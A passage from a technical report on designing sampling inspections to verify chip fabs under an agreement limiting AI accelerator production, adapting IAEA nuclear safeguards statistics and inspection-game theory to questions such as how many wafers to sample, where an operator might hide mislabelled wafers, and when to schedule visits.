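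For example, inspectors could analyse 335 items, clear the fab if none is flagged, and declare a violation if three or more are. If one or two are flagged, they would analyse 392 more and clear the fab if the total flagged across both samples is two or fewer. The next table compares this plan with the others. Each plan has about a 5% chance of missing a fab where 1% of items would be flagged, and the false alarm rates are for a fab where 0.1% would be.

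| Plan | Average analyses, 0.1% flagged | Average analyses, 1% flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 items, stop at first flag | 259 | 95 | 26% |
| 628 items, two flags allowed | 628 | 628 | 3% |
| 335 items, then 392 if needed | 445 | 458 | 3% |
| Wald's test | 415 | 250 | 2% |

Among the plans that keep false alarms low, Wald's test needs the fewest analyses in both columns. The double plan needs almost as few for the honest fab and is easier to write into an agreement, because both sides know there will be one or two rounds.

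### Cheap tests on many wafers, costly tests on few

The larger savings come from giving only some of the sampled wafers the full analysis. Nuclear inspectors have several instruments of different accuracy, and Sanborn's *Attributes Mode Sampling Schemes for International Material Accountancy Verification* shows how to combine many rough measurements with a few accurate ones and still guarantee a chosen detection probability. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* extends the result to any number of instruments.

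In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start with the usual sample size n, which assumes that the operator emptied each falsified item. They then calculate how often the rough instrument would miss falsifications of every smaller size. Because smaller falsifications must be spread over more items, the rough instrument's biggest gap in detection is at some intermediate size. That size determines n₂, the number of items that need the accurate instrument. The other n − n₂ items get only the rough instrument. If some falsifications are too small even for the accurate instrument, the same calculation gives a smaller sample for a third instrument.

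In a fab, the rough test could be a quick image that shows the size and general layout of a die. Suppose the agreement limits computing power, and the goal quantity is the equivalent of 5,000 accelerators. An operator who makes accelerators on a wafer listed as phone processors hides 42 accelerators per wafer, but the quick image would show the substitution. An operator who adds 10% more computing circuits to an approved accelerator might escape the quick image, but hides the equivalent of only 4.2 accelerators per wafer and has to alter ten times as many wafers to reach the goal quantity.

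For a 95% chance of detection among the example fab's 60,000 leading-edge wafers, inspectors would need to sample 1,492 wafers for the first kind of cheating and 151 for the second. They would give 151 wafers a full analysis and the other 1,341 a quick image. At the vendor's starting prices of $50,000 per full analysis and $5,000 per quick image, this would cost about $14 million, compared with $75 million for a full analysis of all 1,492. If the quick image could reveal only changes of 50% or more, 751 wafers would need the full analysis.

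The comparison with uranium fails for some violations. Taking less uranium from a container is harder to notice, but the operator also gains less. But a change to a few hundred cells on a chip could disable a required safeguard and leave the whole accelerator unrestricted. A quick image wouldn't show the change, and the operator would still need to alter only 120 wafers. To find it, inspectors would need to run a detailed test on all 1,492 wafers, unless they could test the safeguard electrically.

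A test of intermediate cost would help here. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) describes one that exposes and images a single layer, recognises its standard cells and compares their statistics between dies. It could reveal a swapped or rearranged block of cells without full delayering, but not a change only to the wiring above.

### Who saves, and what the operator can learn

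Stopping at the first find saves money only when the sample contains something to find. If most fabs are honest, most inspections will run to the full sample, so the inspecting body has to budget for 299 analyses each time. An honest operator benefits more from cheap tests, which leave more of its chips intact, and from confirmation, which protects it from a false accusation, than from early stopping.

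Sequential sampling also lets the operator infer how the inspection is going. If inspectors request one wafer at a time and stop after the 60th, the operator knows they have found something. Under Wald's test, an operator asked for a 327th wafer knows that at least one earlier item was flagged, perhaps months before inspectors reach a conclusion. An operator who had mislabelled wafers could use that time to scrap the remaining ones or alter their records.

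Inspectors could prevent this by drawing the whole sample on the first day, sealing it, analysing it elsewhere and announcing the results on a fixed date. Early stopping would then be less useful, because it would still reduce the number of analyses but every sampled wafer would already have left the fab. Finished wafers could go back to the operator if the seals were intact, but unfinished ones might have spoiled.

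Wald's test has no maximum sample size, so inspectors would also have to choose how many wafers to seal. If 0.1% of a fab's items were flagged, 581 wafers would be enough about 93% of the time. The agreement would need to specify before the first draw what happens in the remaining cases, so that neither side could choose the rule after seeing the results.

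## Where a cheating operator would hide wafers

Most of the calculations so far assume a pattern of cheating, such as five mislabelled lots or one swapped wafer per box, and work out how large a sample is needed to find it. An operator that knows the sampling plan can choose the pattern that the plan is least likely to find. Inspectors can anticipate this and choose the plan that gives them the best chance of finding even its worst-case pattern. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

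*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items, for example from an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production. Dresher was concerned that a violator may tamper with the items before the inspector samples them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. A fab operator can move mislabelled wafers to avoid an inspector, a problem that doesn't arise when checking bolts for faults.

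Suppose a fab has two buildings, the operator hides undeclared wafers in one, and inspectors have time to search only one. If inspectors always search the first building, the operator will use the second. If they toss a coin, they have a 50% chance of choosing the right building whatever the operator does. The operator can also toss a coin, which holds the inspectors to 50% whatever they do. Tossing a coin is each side's minimax strategy, the one with the best worst-case result.

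### The game in the IAEA's manual

The IAEA plans its inspections as if any false entry were deliberate, although it accepts that many are clerical mistakes. Its 1982 manual includes a game in which the operator chooses which items to falsify so as to maximise the chance of escape, and the inspectors choose sample sizes that make this maximum as small as possible. If checking an item costs the same in every stratum, the solution is

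β = (1 − M/T)^n

n_k = n × N_k x_k / T

where T is all the material in the plant, n is the total sample and n_k is the part of it that comes from stratum k. Each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the material.

The uranium plant from the earlier example holds 502,400 kilograms, so the goal quantity of 1,500 kilograms is about 0.3% of the total. A 95% chance of detection requires an n of 1,002. The feed powder makes up 48% of the material and gets 479 checks, compared with 470 under the stratum rule. The pellets get 477 instead of 475, and the other five sample sizes are the same after rounding.

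The results differ slightly because the stratum rule is calculated over the falsified items and the game over the draws, which leads to slightly different approximations. The IAEA treats the two methods as equivalent in practice.

The game also gives the operator's best strategy, which the IAEA dismisses as of no interest to inspectors. By the formula, the operator should falsify 0.3% of the items in every stratum, or about 36 feed containers, 143 pellet containers and a few of everything else. This split is only very slightly better for the operator than others.

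The manual also solves the game for strata that cost different amounts to inspect. It finds that cost makes practically no difference to the sample sizes once inspectors have fixed the goal quantity and the detection probability. The operator could take the whole goal quantity from any stratum that holds enough, so each of those strata needs its full sample however expensive the checks are. Similarly, if inspectors drew fewer wafers of a product because those wafers were expensive to destroy, a fab operator could concentrate the cheating in that product.

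Finding the weak point is harder when the test is imperfect. In an enrichment-plant example from Bevill and colleagues, the operator's best plan took nothing from the natural uranium, even though it looked like the weakest stratum. Extra checks there would therefore not have improved the worst case. They suggest that inspectors with a fixed budget could improve the worst case by moving effort between strata.

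### Packing or spreading 120 wafers

No published inspection game appears to cover a chip fab, so the figures below come from applying the theory to the example fab, which has 90,000 wafers in 3,600 lots. The operator wants to hide 120 wafers, enough for about 5,000 accelerators. It could pack them into five lots by swapping 24 of the 25 wafers in each, or spread them out by swapping one wafer in each of 120 lots. For simplicity, all wafers have the same sampling weight.

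Suppose inspectors can afford to examine 375 wafers. The table shows their chance of detection for three ways of drawing them.

| How inspectors draw 375 wafers | 120 wafers packed into 5 lots | One wafer in each of 120 lots |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 375 lots | 41% | 39% |
| Five from each of 75 lots | 10% | 40% |
| All 25 from each of 15 lots | 2% | 40% |

Inspecting every wafer in the selected lots works well against an operator that spreads illicit wafers across many lots, but an operator that expects this will concentrate them in a few. If inspectors instead draw one random wafer per lot, the chance of detection is about 40% whether the operator spreads the wafers, concentrates them, or does something in between, such as putting 12 in each of ten lots.

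All three plans give every wafer the same 1-in-240 chance of selection, so the sample contains an average of 0.5 mislabelled wafers. If the operator has packed the mislabelled wafers together into full boxes and inspectors open 15 whole boxes, that average comes from a 2% chance of finding 24 mislabelled wafers, when one would have been enough. Drawing one wafer per lot avoids finding several mislabelled wafers in the same lot.

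No plan that examines 375 wafers can guarantee more than a 39% chance of finding at least one of the operator's 120 hidden wafers. If the operator scatters them at random over the whole fab, inspectors have that chance whichever wafers they examine. Inspectors can guarantee 39%, wherever the wafers are hidden, by drawing 375 at random from the whole list. Taking one random wafer from each of 375 random lots gives almost exactly the same chance and ensures that the sample covers 375 different lots.

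The match is less close for large samples. If inspectors take one wafer from each of 1,690 lots, they have a 95% chance of catching an operator that packs but only a 90% chance of catching one that spreads. They would need to sample 2,219 lots to reach 95% against spreading. A sample of one wafer per lot can include at most five packed wafers, so the number found varies less from draw to draw than it does with spread wafers, and inspectors are less likely to find none.

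The wafer must also come from a random position in the box. If inspectors always took the top wafer, the operator could leave that one correct in each of its five packed lots and swap the other 24. Inspectors would then have no chance of detecting the swaps, even if they opened every box in the fab.

If packing and spreading carry nearly the same risk of detection by sampling, other considerations will probably decide between them. If the undeclared chip needs 60 masks, an operator that packs its wafers into five lots has to load masks 300 times, while one that spreads them has to load masks 7,200 times, each time for a single wafer. The extra loads would slow the lithography machines, leave more entries in their logs and probably involve more staff. An operator that worries about exposure counters and whistleblowers would therefore probably pack.

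### Hiding wafers in a lightly sampled product

The operator can also choose which product to hide the wafers in. Suppose inspectors take all 375 draws from the fab's 60,000 leading-edge wafers, of which 45,000 are declared as phone processors and 15,000 as approved accelerators. If they sample both products at the same rate, they have a 53% chance of drawing at least one of 120 mislabelled wafers, whichever product the operator hides them in.

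If inspectors suspected the accelerator wafers more and took 275 of their draws there, their chance of detection would rise to 89% for accelerator wafers and fall to 23% for phone wafers. An operator that knew or guessed this allocation would hide everything among the phone wafers, so the inspectors' worst-case chance of detection would fall by more than half.

Small products need their share of the draws too. A product with only 300 wafers in the building would get two draws at the even rate. If the operator hid 120 wafers there, 40% of the product would be mislabelled, and two draws would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. If inspectors skipped small products to save time, the chance would be zero.

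Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports that inspectors should put more effort into strata where illegal action is more profitable, and that violators will also concentrate their cheating there. So inspectors who sample leading-edge wafers heavily should still expect any cheating to involve those wafers.

The same reasoning can extend beyond wafers. *Global Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*, represents each inspection site or violation route by a single detection probability, and later adds how attractive each violation is. For a fab, the routes would include mislabelled lots, false scrap and wafers missing from the list. Heavier wafer sampling would achieve little if an operator could report good dies as rejects with no risk of being caught.

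### Announcing the rule in advance

Minimax sampling tells inspectors where to look, but an operator may still prefer to cheat and accept the risk. Avenhaus gives a simple condition for deterrence. Let d be the operator's gain from undetected cheating and b its loss if caught, both measured against complying. If there are no false alarms, cheating is worse than complying when

1 − β > d/(b + d)

If the operator's gain from cheating undetected equals its loss from being caught, inspectors need a detection probability above 50%, which requires sampling 519 of the 90,000 wafers. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need 90%, or 1,711 wafers. A sample of 375 deters the operator only if the loss is more than about one and a half times the gain.

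The condition assumes that the operator expects the inspection to happen. Inspections cost money and can produce false alarms, so inspectors who are confident that an operator is honest have a reason to skip them. An operator that expects them to do so has a reason to cheat.

Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Passengers travel without a ticket with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors would check one passenger in 20, and one in 40 would have no ticket. Some cheating continues because checks would not pay for themselves if everyone bought a ticket.

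Arms control has the same problem if false alarms are possible. In Avenhaus's model, an operator never chooses full compliance as long as inspectors decide separately each time whether to inspect.

The solution is inspector leadership, in which the inspectors announce their rule in advance and commit to it. In Avenhaus's version they always inspect, and they announce how readily the test will raise an alarm. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but produces more false alarms. The inspectors' best choice is the least sensitive test at which the operator gains nothing by cheating, and in equilibrium the operator complies. Real inspectors would want a somewhat more sensitive test, because at that point the operator has no reason to prefer complying to cheating.

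von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds a similar effect when an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover (the choice of timing is a subject of its own). If the inspector commits to the same random schedule that it would otherwise have followed in secret, the operator complies for as long as visits remain, and the inspector is better off. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, giving the inspected party notice of the procedures leads it to comply.

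Inspectors could publish that they will take one random wafer from each of 375 random lots, because the operator gains nothing from knowing this rule. They would keep the draw secret, because an operator who knew which lots they would pick could escape detection entirely.

### When the assumptions don't hold

Avenhaus argues that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated. He is replying to officials, who often object that game theorists assume a state will break an agreement it has ratified. But *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, points out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. A model in which the operator always cheats leaves out both points, so a plan based only on catching a cheat could have a false alarm rate that neither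 side would accept.

In the games above, both sides also know the fab equally well, but a real operator knows far more than the inspectors. Minimax protects inspectors against not knowing where the operator has hidden its wafers, but not against underestimating the yield. If 50 dies per wafer work instead of 42, the chance that 375 draws will reveal 5,000 hidden accelerators falls from 39% to 34%. Gaps in the operator's knowledge don't hurt the inspectors, because the minimax figure is already calculated for an operator who knows the plan.

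Payoffs matter more for deciding how many wafers to draw than for choosing which ones. Inspectors can calculate the even sampling rate from the goal quantity and the list alone, but to apply the deterrence condition they need values for b and d, which nobody has measured for AI chips. A government that expected 5,000 accelerators to decide a military contest might accept almost any risk of being caught. Inspectors could still detect the violation, but the threat of inspection would not prevent it.

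An operator might also cheat several times. If it hid 60 wafers on each of two occasions and inspectors drew a fresh sample of 375 each time, it would face a 22% chance of detection on each occasion. Its overall chance of being caught would be 39%, the same as if it hid all 120 at once. In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the operator intends, but only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This result would not hold with a flat penalty.

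For a fab, the most important assumption is that the operator can't change anything after the draw. The IAEA's manual excludes some evasions from its game, such as removing material before inspectors can verify it. In a fab that makes mostly phone processors, the operator has thousands of genuine phone wafers to substitute for a mislabelled one. If it could replace half of the selected mislabelled wafers before they reached the inspection room, the chance of detection would fall from 39% to 22%. If it could replace them all, the chance would be zero for any sample size, so inspectors would have to secure each box as soon as they selected it.

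## Detection over repeated inspections

Inspectors who examine 168 of the example fab's 90,000 wafers have a 20% chance of drawing at least one of 120 mislabelled ones. That is poor protection from a single inspection, but the chance of catching an operator who keeps cheating rises with each further inspection.

### What repeated visits add

If each visit has a probability p of revealing the violation, the operator escapes one visit with probability 1 − p and k visits with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of the k visits reveals it is

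1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table applies this to quarterly visits. A sample of 375 wafers gives the 39% in the last column.

| Quarters of cheating | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 63% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 86% |
| 20 | 64% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |

If each quarterly visit has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, inspectors have a 98.8% chance of catching an operator who cheats for five years, but only a 36% chance if the cheating lasts two quarters. These figures assume that there is a violation to find at every visit, that the chance of detecting it stays the same, and that escaping one visit doesn't change the chance of escaping the next.

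The 98.8% also applies to a very large violation. An operator who hides 120 wafers every quarter makes about 100,000 undeclared accelerators in five years. One who wants only 5,000 could hide six wafers a quarter, and all 20 visits together would have only a 20% chance of finding one. As before, splitting a fixed total over several occasions does not change the overall chance of detection. For a 90% chance of detecting 5,000 accelerators, however the operator spreads them over time, inspectors would have to examine about 1.9% of the wafers every quarter.

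If inspectors choose at random which fabs to visit, p must include the chance of a visit. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study of nuclear inspections for the European Commission, describes an IAEA proposal to give each German store of spent reactor fuel a 20% chance of a random visit each year. If a fab had the same chance of a visit, and each visit had a 39% chance of detecting a violation, p would be about 8% a year, and a fab that cheated for five years would face a 33% chance of detection.

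### False alarms over several years

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each inspection has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest fab has an 18% chance of at least one in 20 inspections. Across five such fabs, the chance of at least one is 63%. Governments should therefore expect an alarm at some honest fab within a few years and agree beforehand how to investigate it.

Keeping an honest fab's chance of a false alarm below 5% over 20 inspections requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.26%, or about one in 390, at each inspection. For the comparison of working-die counts described earlier, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.26% would increase the required sample from 395 wafers to about 494.

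The 18% assumes that false alarms are independent from one visit to the next. If the inspectors' tester always passes more dies than the operator's, the same honest fab could trigger alarms repeatedly. A second alarm is then weak evidence of cheating, unless inspectors have changed the equipment between visits.

### A blind spot that lasts

Drawing a new random sample at each visit makes the draws independent, but the results of different visits are still not independent, because a disguise that defeats the test on one lot will probably defeat it at the next visit, and inspectors will keep missing lots in a building they never enter.

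Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cheating operator has found such a blind spot, in which case no visit will reveal anything. Otherwise, each visit has a 40% chance of detecting the violation. The first visit still has a 20% chance overall, but 20 visits now have only a 50% chance, compared with 98.8% if the visits were independent. Nearly all of the 50% comes from the first few visits.

Clean results also become less informative about a cheating operator. If the operator has escaped detection on four visits, the probability that it is using a blind spot has risen from 50% to 89%, and a fifth visit of the same kind has less than a 5% chance of catching it. Inspectors would do better to vary the inspection, for example by examining dies at another laboratory, sampling at a different production stage or checking the transport track to the next building. They rarely know the probability of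 a blind spot, so the cumulative formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of detection, and real inspections may fall well short of it.

### How far back a visit can reach

Wafers leave the fab when they are finished, so inspectors who sample only what is in the building can't examine production older than the cycle time, which is the time from bare silicon to finished wafer. The example fab's 90-day cycle time is a round-number assumption, and chipmakers don't normally publish the figure for a particular process. The industry usually measures cycle time in days per mask layer, and a design with 60 masks would take 90 days at 1.5 days per layer. Inspectors could check the figure by dividing the number of wafers in process by the number finished per day, which are 90,000 and 1,000 in the example.

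Early in its 90 days of production, a wafer carries too little pattern to show which product it will become. If that stage lasts 20 days, inspectors can recognise the wafer only during the remaining 70. With visits every 91 days, 21 days' worth of production in each quarter would never be recognisable during a visit. An operator who knew the dates could start undeclared lots within the 20 days before one visit, so that inspectors could not yet identify them, and ship them before the next.

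To close this gap, inspectors would have to come at least every 70 days, or about six times a year. But fabs can rush priority lots. If a rushed lot took 45 days and inspectors could recognise it for 35 of them, they would need 11 visits a year. At each visit, they could also select some lots that are early in production and keep them under seal or camera surveillance until the product became recognisable.

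Another option is to archive one die from every wafer, or 1,000 dies a day. Nearly every wafer has some rejected dies, so the archive would use little sellable product. Inspectors would have to watch someone take each die from its wafer, because otherwise the operator could substitute a phone processor from elsewhere.

An archive would remove the timing gap but would not by itself raise the chance of detection. If inspectors drew 168 dies each quarter from a one-year archive of 360,000, a batch of 120 undeclared wafers would be exposed to four draws, each with a 5.4% chance of finding it. Together, the four draws would have a 20% chance, the same as one draw of 168 from a single quarter's wafers.

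### When to use a scarce visit

Inspectors may have fewer visits than quarters to cover. Dresher's 1962 game, as von Stengel describes it, has a fixed number of periods and a smaller number of inspections. The operator can count the visits and may commit a violation in at most one period. The violation is certain to be caught if an inspection falls in the same period, and is otherwise missed. This game reasonably describes a fab without an archive if each period is about as long as the cycle time.

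In an example with four quarters and one visit, the operator gains 1 from a successful violation, loses 1 from a detected one (a penalty factor of one), and scores zero for complying. The game is easiest to solve backward from the last quarter.

If inspectors still have their visit in the last quarter, they will use it and the operator will comply. With two quarters left, let x be the chance that they visit now. An operator who violates now expects (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. One who waits gains 1 if inspectors have used up their visit, which has probability x, and nothing otherwise. The best x makes the two options equally good:

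1 − 2x = x

so x is 1/3, and the operator expects to gain 1/3 either way. For earlier quarters the equation is

1 − 2x = x + (1 − x)V

where V is the operator's expected gain if the visit is still unused next quarter.

| Quarters left, visit unused | Chance of visiting now | Operator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The visit therefore falls in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/5 and in the last with probability 2/5. Inspectors have to save it for the last quarter this often because an operator who sees an early visit can violate safely for the rest of the year. If the operator couldn't see visits, inspectors would choose each quarter with probability 1/4, and the operator's expected gain would fall from 3/5 to 1/2.

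A heavier penalty shifts the visit towards the end of the year. If the operator's loss from detection is nine times the gain from success, inspectors visit in each of the first three quarters with probability 1/13 and in the last with probability 10/13. The operator's expected gain from a violation is then 3/13 of the gain from success.

In von Stengel's extension, the operator may plan several violations, with a different gain from each, and the game ends when inspectors catch one. If penalties are proportional to the gains, the inspectors' best schedule depends only on the number of quarters and visits left and on the penalty factor, not on how many violations the operator plans. In the example, an operator who plans one, two or three equally valuable violations expects to gain 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2, and inspectors visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5 in all three cases. Inspectors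 don't learn what happened in a quarter when they stayed away, so they couldn't follow a schedule that depended on how much cheating had already succeeded.

When the number of visits is fixed, an operator complies only until inspectors have used the last one, even if the inspectors commit publicly to their odds of visiting. von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection. If inspectors decided each quarter by a separate random draw with a 25% chance of a visit, they would still average one visit a year, and an operator's expected gain from one violation would be 1/2 instead of 3/5. However, the workload would be uneven, with no visit in 32% of years and three or more in 5%.

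Both versions of the game overstate how well a sampling visit detects violations, because a real visit might miss one. In the example, if inspectors sampled 375 wafers and kept to the same schedule, an operator who cheated in the first quarter would have about an 8% chance of being caught, rather than 20%.

### How long cheating goes undetected

Nuclear inspectors face a different version of the problem because their evidence lasts. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of about 100 sealed casks of spent fuel. Inspectors check every seal in an annual inventory and can make one or two extra visits during the year to check some of them. If an operator breaks a seal, it stays broken, so the question is how soon inspectors will find it.

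Avenhaus and Krieger list the assumptions needed to model such visits. Each side may plan the whole year in advance or decide as it goes, and visits may fall on any day or only on set dates. Inspectors may want to detect cheating as early as possible or only before some deadline, and their tests may make no errors, miss violations, or also raise false alarms. These options combine into 36 possible models, and they solve four in detail. All four measure success by the average time between the start of cheating and its detection, and assume the operator will cheat at some point.

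The table gives that average in quarters of a year, for visits that never miss a broken seal.

| Operator's plan | Possible dates | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes its start date in advance | Any day | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| Fixes its start date in advance | Ends of quarters | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| Can wait until after a visit | Any day | 2 | 1.33 |
| Can wait until after a visit | Ends of quarters | 2 | 1.33 |

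In the second row, inspectors come at the end of the first, second or third quarter with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. An operator who starts cheating at the beginning of the year, or at the end of the first or second quarter, expects the same 1.83 quarters before detection. The top row is lower because inspectors can choose any day. They draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and come after 4(1 − e^(−u)) quarters, at most about seven and a half months into the year.

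Surprise inspections have no advantage if the operator can wait for the visit before starting a violation. If inspectors come t quarters into the year, a violation begun at the start of the year is detected after t quarters. One begun just after they leave goes undetected until the annual inventory, 4 − t quarters later. A mid-year visit minimises the longer of these delays, making both 2 quarters. If inspectors randomise the date, the average delays still add up to 4 quarters, so at least one is 2 or more. Inspectors could therefore announce a mid-year visit and do as well as with any random date.

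Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that this conclusion is surprising for a study of unannounced inspections. They still recommend this model to authorities that cannot agree on the assumptions, because it gives the longest detection times and is therefore the most cautious.

Which row applies depends on whether the operator can observe inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a later survey of such models, associates unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance, and observable ones with site visits. A fab operator would notice inspectors in its cleanroom, so the lower rows fit visits better. The upper rows might fit remote checks of exposure counters, if the operator couldn't tell when inspectors were reading them.

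When visits sometimes miss the violation, inspectors should come earlier. If one visit has a 39% chance of detection, the best date is 102 days into the year, and the average time to detection rises to 2.9 quarters. For up to three visits on freely chosen days, the study's results for an operator who can wait reduce to

4/(1 + kp)

where k is again the number of visits and p the chance of detection at each. For a single broken seal, p is proportional to the number of seals checked, so one visit that checks 78 seals does as well as two that check 39 each. With 120 wafers to find, doubling the sample less than doubles p. Under the same assumptions, one visit with 750 wafers would take 2.45 quarters on average and two visits with 375 wafers would take 2.24.

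In an article also called *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) add false alarms to the case of two visits a year. The best dates move only slightly, and they conclude that planners may ignore false alarms when choosing dates. False alarms weaken deterrence, however, because an honest operator also suffers losses from them. If visits never miss cheating, deterring it requires the operator's loss from being caught to be at least a third of a year's gain from cheating, plus the expected loss from a false alarm at one visit.

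### Why announced dates are riskier in a fab

The result on announced dates assumes that the broken seal is still there when inspectors arrive. Avenhaus and Krieger leave out what an operator could hide between the announcement and the visit, which they say would need further assumptions. That omission is serious in a fab, where workers could send a box to another building on the overhead track or scrap the wafers before inspectors arrived. An operator could also time its production to avoid the visit. If it starts undeclared lots in the 21-day window described above, inspectors on an announced quarterly visit have no chance of recognising them, whatever the sample size.

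A random day in each quarter would only partly solve this, because an operator visited early in the quarter would know that it had the rest of the quarter free. Inspectors could instead give every day the same 1-in-91 chance of a visit, regardless of when they last came. A lot that they could recognise for 70 days would then have a 54% chance of at least one visit in that time, whatever the operator had observed. With a 20% chance of detection per visit, the operator would face a 14% chance of detection for one batch of 120 wafers, compared with zero under announced dates. (How both sides could trust such a draw is a separate problem.)

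Fab verification also lacks an equivalent of the annual inventory. In the nuclear models, that inventory catches every violation that earlier visits missed, so no violation goes undetected for more than a year. An inventory of a fab in December would find none of the wafers that left in June. An archive of dies or an independent record of exposures could serve the same purpose as the nuclear inventory, but only if the operator could not tamper with it.

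Minimizing average time to detection may also be the wrong aim for a fab. Avenhaus and Krieger prefer it to a deadline because governments can take weeks or months to respond to a violation, so detection a few days before or after the deadline makes little difference. Chips have a natural deadline, though, because inspectors can seize wafers only before the wafers leave the building. With a deadline of one quarter and one visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter, the best plan chooses each date with probability 1/3, and the operator has a 2/3 chance of avoiding detection by the deadline.

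According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the IAEA accepts short notice at some nuclear sites, where cameras cover the period between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. The proposal for German stores gives 24 hours' notice, and inspectors review the recordings when they arrive. To do the same in a fab, inspectors would need cameras on the overhead track, the scrap bins and every exit, and a way to follow individual boxes between them.

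## How nuclear sampling plans performed when their assumptions were tested

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working precedent for sampling inspections in a fab, and most of the formulas so far come from them. The formulas assume that every item in a stratum holds the same amount of material, that an operator takes the same amount from each item it falsifies, and that inspectors know what their instruments can detect. Researchers at the IAEA and several laboratories have changed these assumptions and recalculated the chance of detection. Their results come from calculations and simulations on model plants, not from records of operators who were caught cheating.

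### The detection levels the IAEA plans for

The IAEA's 1982 manual uses a 95% chance of detection in its main examples. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency wrote its Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors check at each type of plant, how often and how thoroughly. The Criteria assume that any state might already be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else inspectors know about that state.

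The IAEA's current glossary describes an approach tailored to each state. Analysts work out how the state could obtain enough material for a bomb, then set targets, such as the required chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth within a given period. One example in the glossary is checking fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. The plans for individual states are internal, so outsiders can't tell which plants are checked at the 20% detection level and which at 90%. If the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it may check some plants there less than the Criteria would require. Rival governments signing a first agreement on fabs would have no such finding, so they would probably need something closer to the Criteria.

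The required detection probability also depends on whether inspectors can check again later. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, explain that the IAEA requires a high detection probability before spent reactor fuel goes into storage casks, because inspectors can't easily check it afterwards. Wafers reach a similar point when the fab saws them and sends the dies for packaging. An agreement could therefore accept a modest detection probability for unfinished wafers and require a high one for finished wafers.

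### Rounding errors and unequal items

The approximate sample-size formula's slight excess, mentioned earlier, is a minor problem. For five mislabelled lots among 3,600, the excess is one lot out of 1,623. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr suggest using the exact probability where samples are expensive. That could save at most three full chip analyses, worth $150,000 at the vendor's starting price quoted earlier.

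Unequal items can matter more, because the formula assumes every item holds the average amount, while an operator who wants to falsify as few items as possible will choose the fullest. Jaech and Donoho adjusted the sample sizes for this, first for strata whose items cluster around a few typical weights and then for a more general scatter. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treated each item's mass as random and assumed that the operator empties as few items as possible. The number of emptied items then varies too, so they judged plans by the average sample size and the average chance of drawing an emptied item.

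Suppose the 12,000 containers in the uranium example from the IAEA's manual still average 20 kilograms each, but their weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The heaviest 59 then hold about 1,500 kilograms, so the operator could take that amount by emptying only those instead of 75. The planned sample of 470 would have about a 90% chance of including one of the emptied containers, instead of 95%. Inspectors could correct for this by putting the heaviest containers in a separate stratum, since the operator declares each weight.

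A fab operator who reports good wafers as scrap could choose the ones that tested best. If 15,000 accelerator wafers average 42 working dies with a standard deviation of four, the best 94 hold about 5,000 working dies. The earlier plan to check 48 scrap entries had a 95% chance of catching at least one of 120 false entries, but the chance would fall to just over 91% if there were only 94. Inspectors couldn't sort these entries by yield, because the operator would report the wafers as broken.

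### Three instruments in a spent fuel pond

Reactor operators store spent fuel under water in assemblies, which are bundles of fuel pins. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. To steal 8 kilograms, an operator has to take 384 pins, from as few as four assemblies or as many as 384.

Inspectors have three instruments. A handheld viewer shows the glow that spent fuel gives off in water. It takes a few seconds per assembly, but reveals a theft only if every pin is gone. A camera takes a minute or two and reveals a theft of at least 30% of the pins. A gamma-ray scanner takes about seven minutes and can reveal a single missing pin. The table shows how these limits affect the plan for a 90% chance of detection.

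| Pins taken per assembly | Fewest assemblies the operator must falsify | Instruments that reveal it | Assemblies those instruments check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 14 | Scanner | 379 |
| 29 to 95 | 5 | Scanner, camera | 922 |
| All 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |

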